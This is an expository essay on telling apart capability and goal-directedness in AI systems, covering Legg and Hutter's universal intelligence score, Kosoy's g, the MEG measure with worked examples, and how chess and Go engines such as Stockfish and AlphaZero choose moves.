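# Capability and goal-directedness in AI systems: game engines, base language models and assistants

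## Two questions about a system: what it can do and what it aims at

Discussions of advanced AI often conflate capability and goal-directedness. Capability is how well a system performs in the environments it encounters. Goal-directedness is the degree to which aiming at one particular outcome explains the system's behaviour. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether a system with enough broad capability will also be goal-directed.

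Three kinds of system show why capability and goal-directedness need separate names. A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. It plays far better than any human, and every move it makes is aimed at winning, but it cannot summarise a letter because it has no way to receive one. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It can continue a contract, a computer program or a family quarrel, often very well, but it does not steer them all toward a single outcome. An assistant is a language model trained further to follow instructions and behave as a consistent helper. It can also do many things, and its aim depends mostly on what the user has just typed. Of the three, the engine can do the narrowest range of things but aims most firmly at one outcome.

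### Policies, environments and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on the observations so far. An environment is whatever receives the actions and returns observations, such as a chess game, a web browser or a conversation. A reward is a number that the environment returns with each observation to indicate how good the current situation is.

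*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a small game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2). The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats. With fair coins, the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average, and "always guess 0" earns 25. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess 2" wins 81% of rounds and "always guess 1" only 18%. A better policy than any of these is to count the heads and change the guess when the coins look biased.

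A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The environment sends a reward while the system runs, whereas a utility function can be purely an observer's description, with nothing inside the system that corresponds to it. Suppose a player guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads, and always guesses 0. He earns half of what he could. He may be bad at the game, or he may be trying to leave with as little money as possible, in which case 0 is a perfect choice. We can distinguish these explanations by switching to coins that nearly always land tails. Guessing 0 now wins most rounds, so a player who wants to lose will switch to 2, while a player who is merely stuck on 0 will make more money. Goal-directedness concerns what a system aims at, and formal measures of it exist.

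### A single score for capability

Legg and Hutter were after a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the policy under test and μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the policy collects in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024,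 and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. The policy's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is the sum of these weighted rewards. No computer can calculate it exactly, because no program computes K.

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose theirs with Occam's razor in mind, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58. Weights that favour simple environments reward, on average, a system that prefers simple explanations. A complex environment, which gets little weight, can still be easy. It may have an enormously rich structure and give full reward whatever the system does, so that any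 policy is optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious attempt but rejects the step from Occam's razor to the formula.

In the formula, goals belong to the environments, each of which has its own rule for giving reward. One environment in the sum is a series of chess games in which each win earns a small reward and each loss earns nothing. Another is the same series with the rewards swapped, which takes a few more bits to describe. A policy that always plays to win does well in the first and badly in the second. A policy that follows the reward learns to win in the first and lose in the second, so it scores higher on the two combined. A high Υ therefore doesn't show whether a system favours winning chess games, losing them or anything else in particular.

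The formula is not quite neutral about goals either, because it counts only what a system does in response to reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this choice. They allow that a system without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. The choice fits a reinforcement learner well but a base model badly, since a reward signal has no effect on a base model without further training. A base model may be able to play a decent game of chess but not do so unless its prompt calls for chess. To find out what such a model can do, someone first has to write a prompt that brings out the skill. Capability in this sense is performance under conditions meant to elicit it, which leaves open what the system does the rest of the time.

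### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging objection to the score is that it depends heavily on the reference machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for measuring the complexity of a long string, because one general-purpose machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so changing machines shifts any complexity by at most a constant number of bits. But that constant can have a huge effect on the weights, since a shift of 1,000 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 2^1,000. If the machine has chess built in as a one-bit instruction, chess alone has a weight of one half, and a good chess engine gets about half of the highest possible score.

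AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer can run, and by construction it has the highest possible Υ for its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to zero when a different reference machine is used. Their argument uses an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and full reward forever after any other first action. If the reference machine is chosen so that this environment carries nearly all of the total weight, AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

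The trick also works in reverse, and can make any policy that a computer can run, such as "do nothing", score close to the maximum. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the system follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the machine gives this environment enough weight, the policy scores almost as well as possible. Requiring that the rigged machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs does little to rule out the rigged one. For example, if the threat of zero reward only has to keep a reward-maximiser on the policy when the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

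A program that predicts a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, which gradually corrects bad starting assumptions. A program that acts never sees what its other actions would have brought, so if it starts out believing that deviating from a particular course of action is fatal, it can hold that belief forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to extra exploration as a partial remedy. Exploration helps the agent but doesn't change the measure Υ, whose weights still depend on which machine someone chose.

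Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for very capable systems and simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but there is no criterion for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking for a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that none exists. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the desirable properties of such a machine as elusive. Testing a system in many environments is still a good idea, but a claim that one system is broader than another means little without a list of the environments.

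### Level and breadth

Even with an agreed reference machine, a single number would hide the difference between level and breadth, which matters when comparing an engine with a language model. Level is how well a system does in one environment, and breadth is how many environments it does well in. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose value V for chess is very high. Its Υ is very low because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, which gives it a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Suppose, for illustration, that chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. A perfect chess record then adds about 10^(−301) to Υ, while an average reward of 0.01 in a single twenty-bit environment adds about 10^(−8).

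On this measure, Deep Blue scores lower than a simple learner that Legg and Hutter describe. The learner keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. The ranking is correct about breadth, though it seems perverse given how well Deep Blue plays chess. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

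A 2024 scheme by Morris and colleagues avoids the awkwardness by rating performance relative to skilled adults separately from generality. It classes AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile. It classes the chat models of that time as general, but at the lowest performance level, "emerging".

### Autonomy and efficacy

Everyday talk of "agentic" AI mixes goal-directedness with autonomy (acting without supervision) and efficacy (the power to change the environment). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, generality and what they call goal complexity. They apply these grades to AlphaGo, OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

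| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system at autonomy level 2 needs a person to stay engaged and ready to take over, while a level 4 system handles everything by itself in certain circumstances. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at level 3. AlphaGo has a single built-in aim, to maximise its probability of winning at Go, while Claude takes its task from the user, so we can infer little from their shared level about how goal-directed either system is.

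The efficacy grade combines how much a system can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. Slight control over physical things gets a 3, the same as moderate influence through people. AlphaGo has the lowest grade of the four because a Go board is a closed simulation. If someone connected it to a bank account that paid out on every win, its efficacy would go up, but its moves and its aim would stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

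Goal complexity is a kind of capability, though it sounds like goal-directedness. It grades how complicated a goal the system can handle, including how many subgoals and trade-offs the goal involves. AlphaGo gets a 2 because it pursues one goal through a long sequence of moves, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 because it copes sensibly with complicated requests. If the grades measured how strongly each system pursues a goal, AlphaGo would probably score higher. The two researchers based the grades on their own judgement of how each system works, and their cases don't include a base model.

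*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework and has the same gap. It turns autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality into four separate entry conditions for a catalogue of 30 deployed agents. A product meets the goal-complexity condition if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. This is a reasonable check that a product can carry out a longer task, but a product could pass it and take up a completely different goal with the next message.

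### A first placement

Classifying systems by breadth and goal-directedness gives a table with four cells. The table leaves out capability level, since a system in any cell may be strong or weak at what it does. An assistant in ordinary conversation is clearly broad, but its goal-directedness is hard to classify because it may pursue a user's goal steadily for an hour and then drop it when the user asks for something else. The least certain of the four placements is the long-task agent, an assistant that runs in a loop with tools and memory until a task is finished. Its persistence might come from the model, or from a loop that keeps giving it the same instruction. All four placements are first guesses based on how people build these systems, and they still need testing against behaviour.

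| | Weakly goal-directed | Strongly goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A chess program that copies the move a human would most likely make (first guess) | A chess engine that plays to win (first guess) |
| **Broad** | A base model (first guess) | A long-task agent (first guess) |

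## How goal-directedness toward one utility function is measured

Any measure of goal-directedness has to deal with an awkward fact, which is that every possible behaviour is the best possible behaviour for some utility function. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding one. Take any policy, and let h be the history so far and a the next action. Define

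U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises U perfectly because it earns 1 at every step and every other policy earns less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies the recipe to a creature twitching on the ground. If the utility function returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does, the creature maximises that function perfectly.

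Shah's recipe shows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, since the twitching creature does so and nobody would call it goal-directed. Shah was answering an argument that very intelligent systems will pursue goals. The argument relies on theorems about rational choice, which show that an agent that breaks certain rules of consistency will sometimes pick an option that is certain to leave it worse off than another. A very intelligent system should avoid such mistakes, so it should look as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function and therefore, according to the argument, pursue goals.

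There are two obvious ways to make the question meaningful again. One is to penalise complicated utility functions, such as Shah's U, which has to contain a complete description of the policy. The other is to allow only utility functions that refer to results, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, and not to the system's own actions. Both approaches have produced formal measures, which are based on an idea from the philosophy of mind.

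### Ascribing a goal because it helps prediction

In *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses the purpose of the system's parts, such as a thermostat's switch that turns on the heating below a set temperature. The intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

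The intentional stance works well for a strong chess engine. A weaker player who knows nothing about the engine's code can predict that it will win, though not what its next move will be. Shah's utility function U is useless for prediction, because an observer must already know how the twitching creature will twitch in order to write down its U.

Orseau and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a statistical test that compares two families of explanation for a path through a small simulated world. A "device" is a rule that turns the history so far directly into probabilities for the next action, and an "agent" pursues a utility function with occasional random moves. Within each family, simpler explanations start with a higher probability, and the test calculates how probable each family is given the path. The test attributed running in circles to a device, because a short rule describes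 it, and going straight to a particular zone to an agent.

### Kosoy's measure g

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, penalises complicated utility functions. Her measure g uses K, the program length that sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's capability score. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives this version:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

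Here π is the policy under test, U is a candidate utility function, and M is a reference machine. M fixes a prior, which is the starting probability of each environment the system could be in. The minimum runs over every policy π′ whose expected utility under that prior is at least as high as π's.

To calculate g, an observer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a utility function and a prior.
2. Work out how much utility the policy can expect under them.
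3. Among all the policies that do at least as well, find the one with the shortest program.
4. Subtract the number of bits needed to describe the utility function and the prior together.
5. Repeat for every other choice of utility function and prior, and keep the highest result.

A policy therefore has a g of 1,000 if, for some goal and prior, every equally successful policy takes at least 1,000 more bits to describe than the goal and prior together. The goal is then a short explanation of complicated behaviour.

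Suppose a policy's shortest program has 10,000 bits. Shah's utility function for it also takes about 10,000 bits, because it contains the whole policy. The minimum in the formula is at most 10,000, because the policy itself is among those considered, so the difference is about zero or less. Now suppose that a simpler utility function and its prior take 1,500 bits together, and that the shortest program that does as well as the policy has 9,000. The difference for this pair is 7,500. A long program isn't enough for a high g, because no short utility function would single out a policy that was just a list of 10,000 coin flips. But a high g does require a long program, since g can exceed the length of the policy's shortest program by at most a small constant. Doing nothing takes only a short program, so its g is close to zero whatever the goal.

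An observer also gains nothing by rigging the prior. A prior like the one in Leike and Hutter, with nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes deviation from a policy, can make any policy look sensible. But such a prior has to contain the policy, so its description is just as long, and the subtraction removes the advantage. Kosoy also objects that Legg and Hutter's score depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice matters much less here, because the formula searches over the machine that defines the prior, so changing the machine used to measure K shifts g by at most a constant.

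### A non-dogmatic prior and the specialist

Kosoy wants the prior to be non-dogmatic, meaning that it must not rule out environments altogether. In her 2023 version, this follows from M being a general-purpose machine. Such a machine can run every program, so the prior gives some probability to every environment that a program can describe. For example, an observer may assume that a system is very probably playing chess, but must leave some probability for other environments.

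This matters for a specialist that plays one game superbly but earns no reward in any other environment. The argument here is reasoning from Kosoy's definition, not one of Kosoy's theorems. Suppose the utility function is a general one, such as "collect as much reward as possible in whatever environment turns up", with the total reward always between 0 and 1, and the prior gives the game a probability of 0.999. A rival policy can then score up to about 0.001 lower in the game on average and make up the difference with easy rewards in the other environments. Some of these rivals may have much shorter programs, and a single short one is enough to lower the minimum.

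The observer can avoid this loss with a utility function that counts only wins in the game. A rival then gains nothing by succeeding at other tasks, so the specialist's failure at them no longer lowers its score. The description of the utility function or of the prior must include the rules of the game, and the specialist's score drops by their length. A board game's rules are short compared with a program that plays it well. A specialist can therefore still have a high g under the non-dogmatic prior, but the prior gives the observer a reason to choose a goal as narrow as the specialist's skill.

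### Why computing time has to count

A more serious problem, for specialists and generalists alike, is that K measures a program's length but not its running time. A very short program can play chess perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game. It would never finish in practice, but it still counts as a policy that does at least as well as any real engine, so the minimum in the formula is tiny and the engine's g is close to zero.

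A commenter on Kosoy's article made the general version of this objection. A program can approximate AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, by explicitly searching for the actions that maximise U. Its length is roughly that of U, plus a constant for the search routine, plus the few bits needed to name an enormous number that sets how thorough the search is. The program could pursue U almost perfectly and still have a low g. Kosoy agreed that the point was important, and replied that she regards the version based on K as a toy model and that a realistic one would also have to count computation.

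Her bounded version replaces K with a complexity score that has five components: the length of the program that produces the policy, the time and memory that program uses (roughly, training), and the time and memory the finished policy uses when it runs. The times enter as logarithms. Searching through all 100-bit strings takes about 2^100 steps, so it adds about 100 to the score, roughly as much as writing the right string into the program would. The observer sets a weight for each component. If the weights on computation are high enough, the exhaustive chess player no longer has a low score, and a fast engine can get a substantial g toward winning.

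Nobody can calculate g for a real engine, because no program computes K, and the bounded version still requires a comparison with every policy that uses fewer resources. Even a very high g would not determine the exact utility function. Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly goal-directed policy has essentially only one, but a reader found a counterexample to her wording: in Go, a bizarre position that the policy never reaches could be worth −1.01 instead of −1 without changing any move. Kosoy accepted the correction and suggested repairs. She disagrees, however, with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argued from constructions like Shah's that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a utility function. Her measure shows that simplicity can exclude Shah's U, but whether it leaves close to a single utility function is still an open question.

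### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which can be computed for small problems. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse smells where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The observer picks the direction the mouse moves as the decision variable and whether it gets the cheese as the target variable. The utility function depends only on the target, with +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

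The observer then needs to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. Assuming that it always takes the cheese would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, and for each one take the policy that reaches this average while being as random as possible in every other way. "Entropy" is the technical name for this randomness. In a single decision, these maximum-entropy policies have the form

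π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, s))

where s is what the system observes, a is the action, U(a, s) is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β says how competently the imagined mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, as β grows it takes the cheese more and more reliably, and at negative values it avoids the cheese.

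MEG is the predictive success of the best-fitting β, minus the predictive success of a coin toss:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and a fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats of information.

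For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is log 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The model with this β gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives them log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG toward getting the cheese. A mouse that always takes the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

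For a longer task the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, so that the value of each action includes what can follow from it. The algorithm guesses a β and compares the average utility of the model with that of the real system. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if it does worse, until the two averages match.

Several properties follow from the definition:

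- The score is never negative. It is zero for a system that acts completely at random, and it reaches its maximum when the system follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, so a longer task allows a higher score.
- Multiplying all utilities by two changes nothing, since β halves to compensate. This is a real gain over simply fixing β at 1. With a fixed β, a mouse that always takes the cheese would look more strongly directed at cheese worth 2 than at cheese worth 1, with average log probabilities of −0.018 and −0.13.
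- A system has zero MEG toward anything it cannot influence.
- A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's results are an accident, and never getting the cheese is as suspicious as always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a minus sign to any system that does worse than chance.

They also prove that if a system can affect a distant result only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high toward some utility function over that state as it does toward the distant result. An observer who suspects that a system is aiming at something next week can therefore look for evidence in its effects on the world by tomorrow.

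If the observer doesn't know the goal, the algorithm can search a class of utility functions, for example all those that a small neural network can represent, and report the highest MEG it finds. The search may miss the utility function with the highest MEG, so the result is a lower bound.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square above where its move would take it. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

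In one experiment, a good policy chose its moves at random a fraction of the time, from 10% to 90%. As that fraction rose, MEG toward the real reward fell toward zero. So did the highest MEG over all the utility functions that the neural network used in the search could represent. This is reassuring, because a flexible enough search might have found some goal in almost random behaviour.

The other experiment kept the policy optimal and made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and four. MEG toward the real reward fell, because doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at anything when many policies do well. The version of MEG that searched for a goal stayed high. An optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares explains its path better than the real reward does, and by MEG's standard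 this narrower goal is the correct result.

These small demonstrations on a grid of 40 squares show that the measured values rise and fall as expected, but they give little evidence of how the method would work on a large system.

### Where MEG can mislead

The choice of variables matters most. If the target includes the system's own actions, Shah's problem returns, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score toward doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score can be far too low. For a system that follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction. A system with a low MEG may still have a goal, because a low score means only that the chosen variables contain little evidence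 of one.

The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the environment and get completely different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may also predict it poorly in new ones. Suppose a mouse has only ever found cheese under a red lamp. "Get the cheese" and "go to the red lamp" predict its moves equally well until someone moves the lamp away from the cheese.

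Kenton and colleagues (2023) build this kind of intervention into their definition. They count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when the effects of its actions changed. A player in the coin game who switches guesses when the coins change would pass. But their test gives only a yes or no, and a person must first decide which variables describe the system's surroundings and which describe the mechanisms behind them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining intervention with a graded score, but leave this to future work.

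Another weakness of MEG is that it compares the goal-based explanation only with random behaviour, whereas Dennett asked whether the intentional stance predicts better than the alternatives, including the design stance. A toy on wheels with one wire that makes it roll toward the smell of cheese would get the cheese every time and score 0.69, the same as a mouse that has worked out where the cheese is. Orseau and colleagues' test would at least compare the wire and the goal as rival explanations.

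There are also practical problems. An observer can estimate the system's side of the calculation from records of its behaviour, but has to run other policies in the environment to find out what they would have achieved. This is easy for a chess program but mostly impossible for a system that deals with people and businesses. In large environments, the calculation may be infeasible even when those policies can be run.

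Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. Two of their weaker examples involve a mouse in a maze. In the first, the maze has no cheese, so all behaviours are equally good ways of getting cheese, and MEG gives every mouse a score of zero. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which would make all behaviours equally directed at the missing cheese. But zero seems right, since nothing a mouse does in that maze could be evidence that it is pursuing cheese. In the second, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse wherever it goes, and they suspect that the result depends on how one models the situation. It depends on this less than they suggest, because if every policy leads to the same utility, the most random policy with that utility chooses uniformly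 at random, and MEG is zero by definition.

Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops hunger. If that piece is the only food ever in the maze, the three goals give the same utilities and therefore the same MEG. An observer can separate them by adding a second piece or a different food, but the new maze will always leave some finer distinction untested.

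Another example has two mice racing for the same cheese while watching each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor nose or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. The causal models behind MEG cannot represent two decisions that influence each other. Game theory has tools for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible strategies. This limitation is a substantial gap because many AI systems deal with people or with other AI systems.

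Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number for goal-directedness belongs to a system the way its weight does. MEG depends on the choice of environment, decision and utility function, and its inventors present it that way. But two observers who make the same choices will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse, so the measurement is objective in that sense.

### A specialist and a generalist in ten environments

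How a narrow system compares with a broad one depends on the choice of utility function. For example, a specialist and a generalist might each face ten environments, with one choice between a right and a wrong answer in each. The specialist is always right in the first environment and guesses in the other nine, so on average it is right 55% of the time. The generalist is right 80% of the time in all ten.

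The first utility function gives a point for being right in the first environment and ignores the other nine. The specialist is always right in that environment, like the perfect mouse, and scores 0.69. The generalist is right 80% of the time, like the 80% mouse, and scores 0.19. The other nine environments don't affect either score, since the model of an agent with this goal assigns equal probability to both choices there.

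If the utility function instead gives one point for each right answer in any of the ten environments, the generalist scores 0.193 nats in each, or 1.93 in total. The specialist is harder to predict from this utility function and scores only 0.05 in total. Because every point is worth the same, the model must assign the same accuracy to every environment, and the best fit is 55%. In the first environment, this prediction beats a coin toss by log 0.55 − log 0.5, or 0.095 nats. In each of the other nine, it does 0.005 nats worse than a coin toss, because the specialist is guessing there.

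| | Average success | MEG toward being right in the first environment | MEG toward being right in as many of the ten as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 55% | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Generalist | 80% | 0.19 | 1.93 |
| Highest possible | 100% | 0.69 | 6.93 |

The order reverses when the utility function covers just the first two environments, with the specialist's score falling to 0.26 and the generalist's rising to 0.39. Which of the two is more goal-directed therefore depends on which goal is specified.

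If the goal is left open, the comparison favors breadth. Suppose the observer considers every utility function that gives each environment some weight, and keeps the highest MEG for each system. The specialist gets 0.69, from the function that counts only the first environment. The generalist gets 1.93, from the one that counts all ten equally. At the same accuracy, the generalist would score higher than the specialist with only four environments. With ten, it would match the specialist's score if it were right just over 68% of the time. Being right more often than chance in many environments is harder to attribute to accident than being right in one, so breadth itself adds evidence of a goal. Dividing each score by the highest possible one removes this advantage. The specialist then gets 100% of the maximum for the one environment its best-fitting goal covers, and the generalist gets 28%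 of the maximum for ten.

In the last column of the table, every right answer counts the same, so MEG depends only on the average success rate. A rate of 55% always gives 0.05 and a rate of 80% always gives 1.93, however the right answers are spread over the environments. Above chance level, a higher success rate always means a higher MEG. A researcher who measured goal-directedness toward "doing well everywhere" would therefore find that more capable systems are more goal-directed, whatever the systems were like.

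## Chess and Go engines: strongly goal-directed in one game

A chess engine is the closest real system to the specialist in the ten-environment example. The specialist guesses in the other nine environments, but an engine can't answer there at all, because it only accepts chess positions and returns chess moves. Within chess, an engine is one of the clearest examples anyone has built of a system that aims at one outcome. Its parts are also simple enough to show which of them produce that aim and how far the aim extends.

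### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. Its evaluation scores how good a single position is, and its search tries sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to.

The search assumes that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. Suppose the engine is comparing two moves for White. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White 0.3 pawns ahead. After the second, the first reply the engine examines leaves White a pawn behind. The engine can now reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black already has a reply that makes it worse for White than the first move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result. Stockfish adds riskier shortcuts, such as searching less deeply after moves that seem unpromising. It also plays out any pending captures before it evaluates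 a position, because counting the pieces halfway through an exchange of queens would be misleading.

Stockfish's evaluation used to be based on human chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version as a weighted sum of handwritten features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the evaluation instead. The program has to recalculate only part of this network after a typical move, which makes the network fast enough to run at every position. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network scored 63% of the points against the version without it. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in Stockfish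 16.1.

### How AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo choose a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network with two outputs. The policy output (or policy network) gives a probability for each legal move, as a first suggestion of which moves to consider. The value output (or value network) estimates the expected result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The open-source engines Leela Chess Zero (for chess) and KataGo (for Go) follow the same design.

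All three refine these first impressions with Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

1. Start from the position on the board and walk down the tree of positions already examined, choosing a move at each one.
2. On reaching a new position, run the network on it to get move probabilities and a value.
3. Carry the value back up the path and update the average for every move along it.
4. Repeat, typically hundreds or thousands of times, then play the move that the search visited most often.

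In step 1, the search usually picks the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found after the move so far, P(a) is its probability from the policy network, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position together, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and N = 100. A favourite with P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 80 tries gets 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. An outsider with P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and 4 tries gets 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the search looks at the outsider next. If the outsider turns out badly, its Q falls and the search goes back to the favourite.

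AlphaZero searches much more selectively than Stockfish. In their 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, and AlphaZero didn't lose any of the 100 games.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. When a game ends, the rules give it a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

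(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a)

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here v is the value that the network predicted, p(a) is the probability it gave to move a, and q(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to a. The first part teaches the network to predict results, and the second teaches it to suggest at first glance what the search would choose after longer work. Apart from the rules, z is the only thing that tells the program what counts as good play.

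Much of Stockfish's ability to evaluate positions now comes indirectly from the same source. Its developers trained the network in Stockfish 19, the newest major release, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored.

### Playing strength in 2026

According to the notes for Stockfish 18, the program is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and reaches over 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in the developers' own tests. Elo is the usual scale of playing strength, and a 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56% in a match.

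Stockfish also dominates tournaments that its developers don't run. In the Top Chess Engine Championship season that ended in April 2026, it beat a newcomer called Reckless in the final by 59 to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. This was its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In earlier finals, Stockfish had usually played Leela.

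Only rating differences within a list are meaningful, because each list has its own scale, time limits and type of game. Stockfish 18 had 3,612 points on the list in Schüle (2026), *CEGT*, and 4,093 on one of the lists in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Pohl (2026), who runs another list, calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines are so much stronger than humans that no realistic human rating exists for them.

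The best public evidence for Go is older. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. They targeted KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

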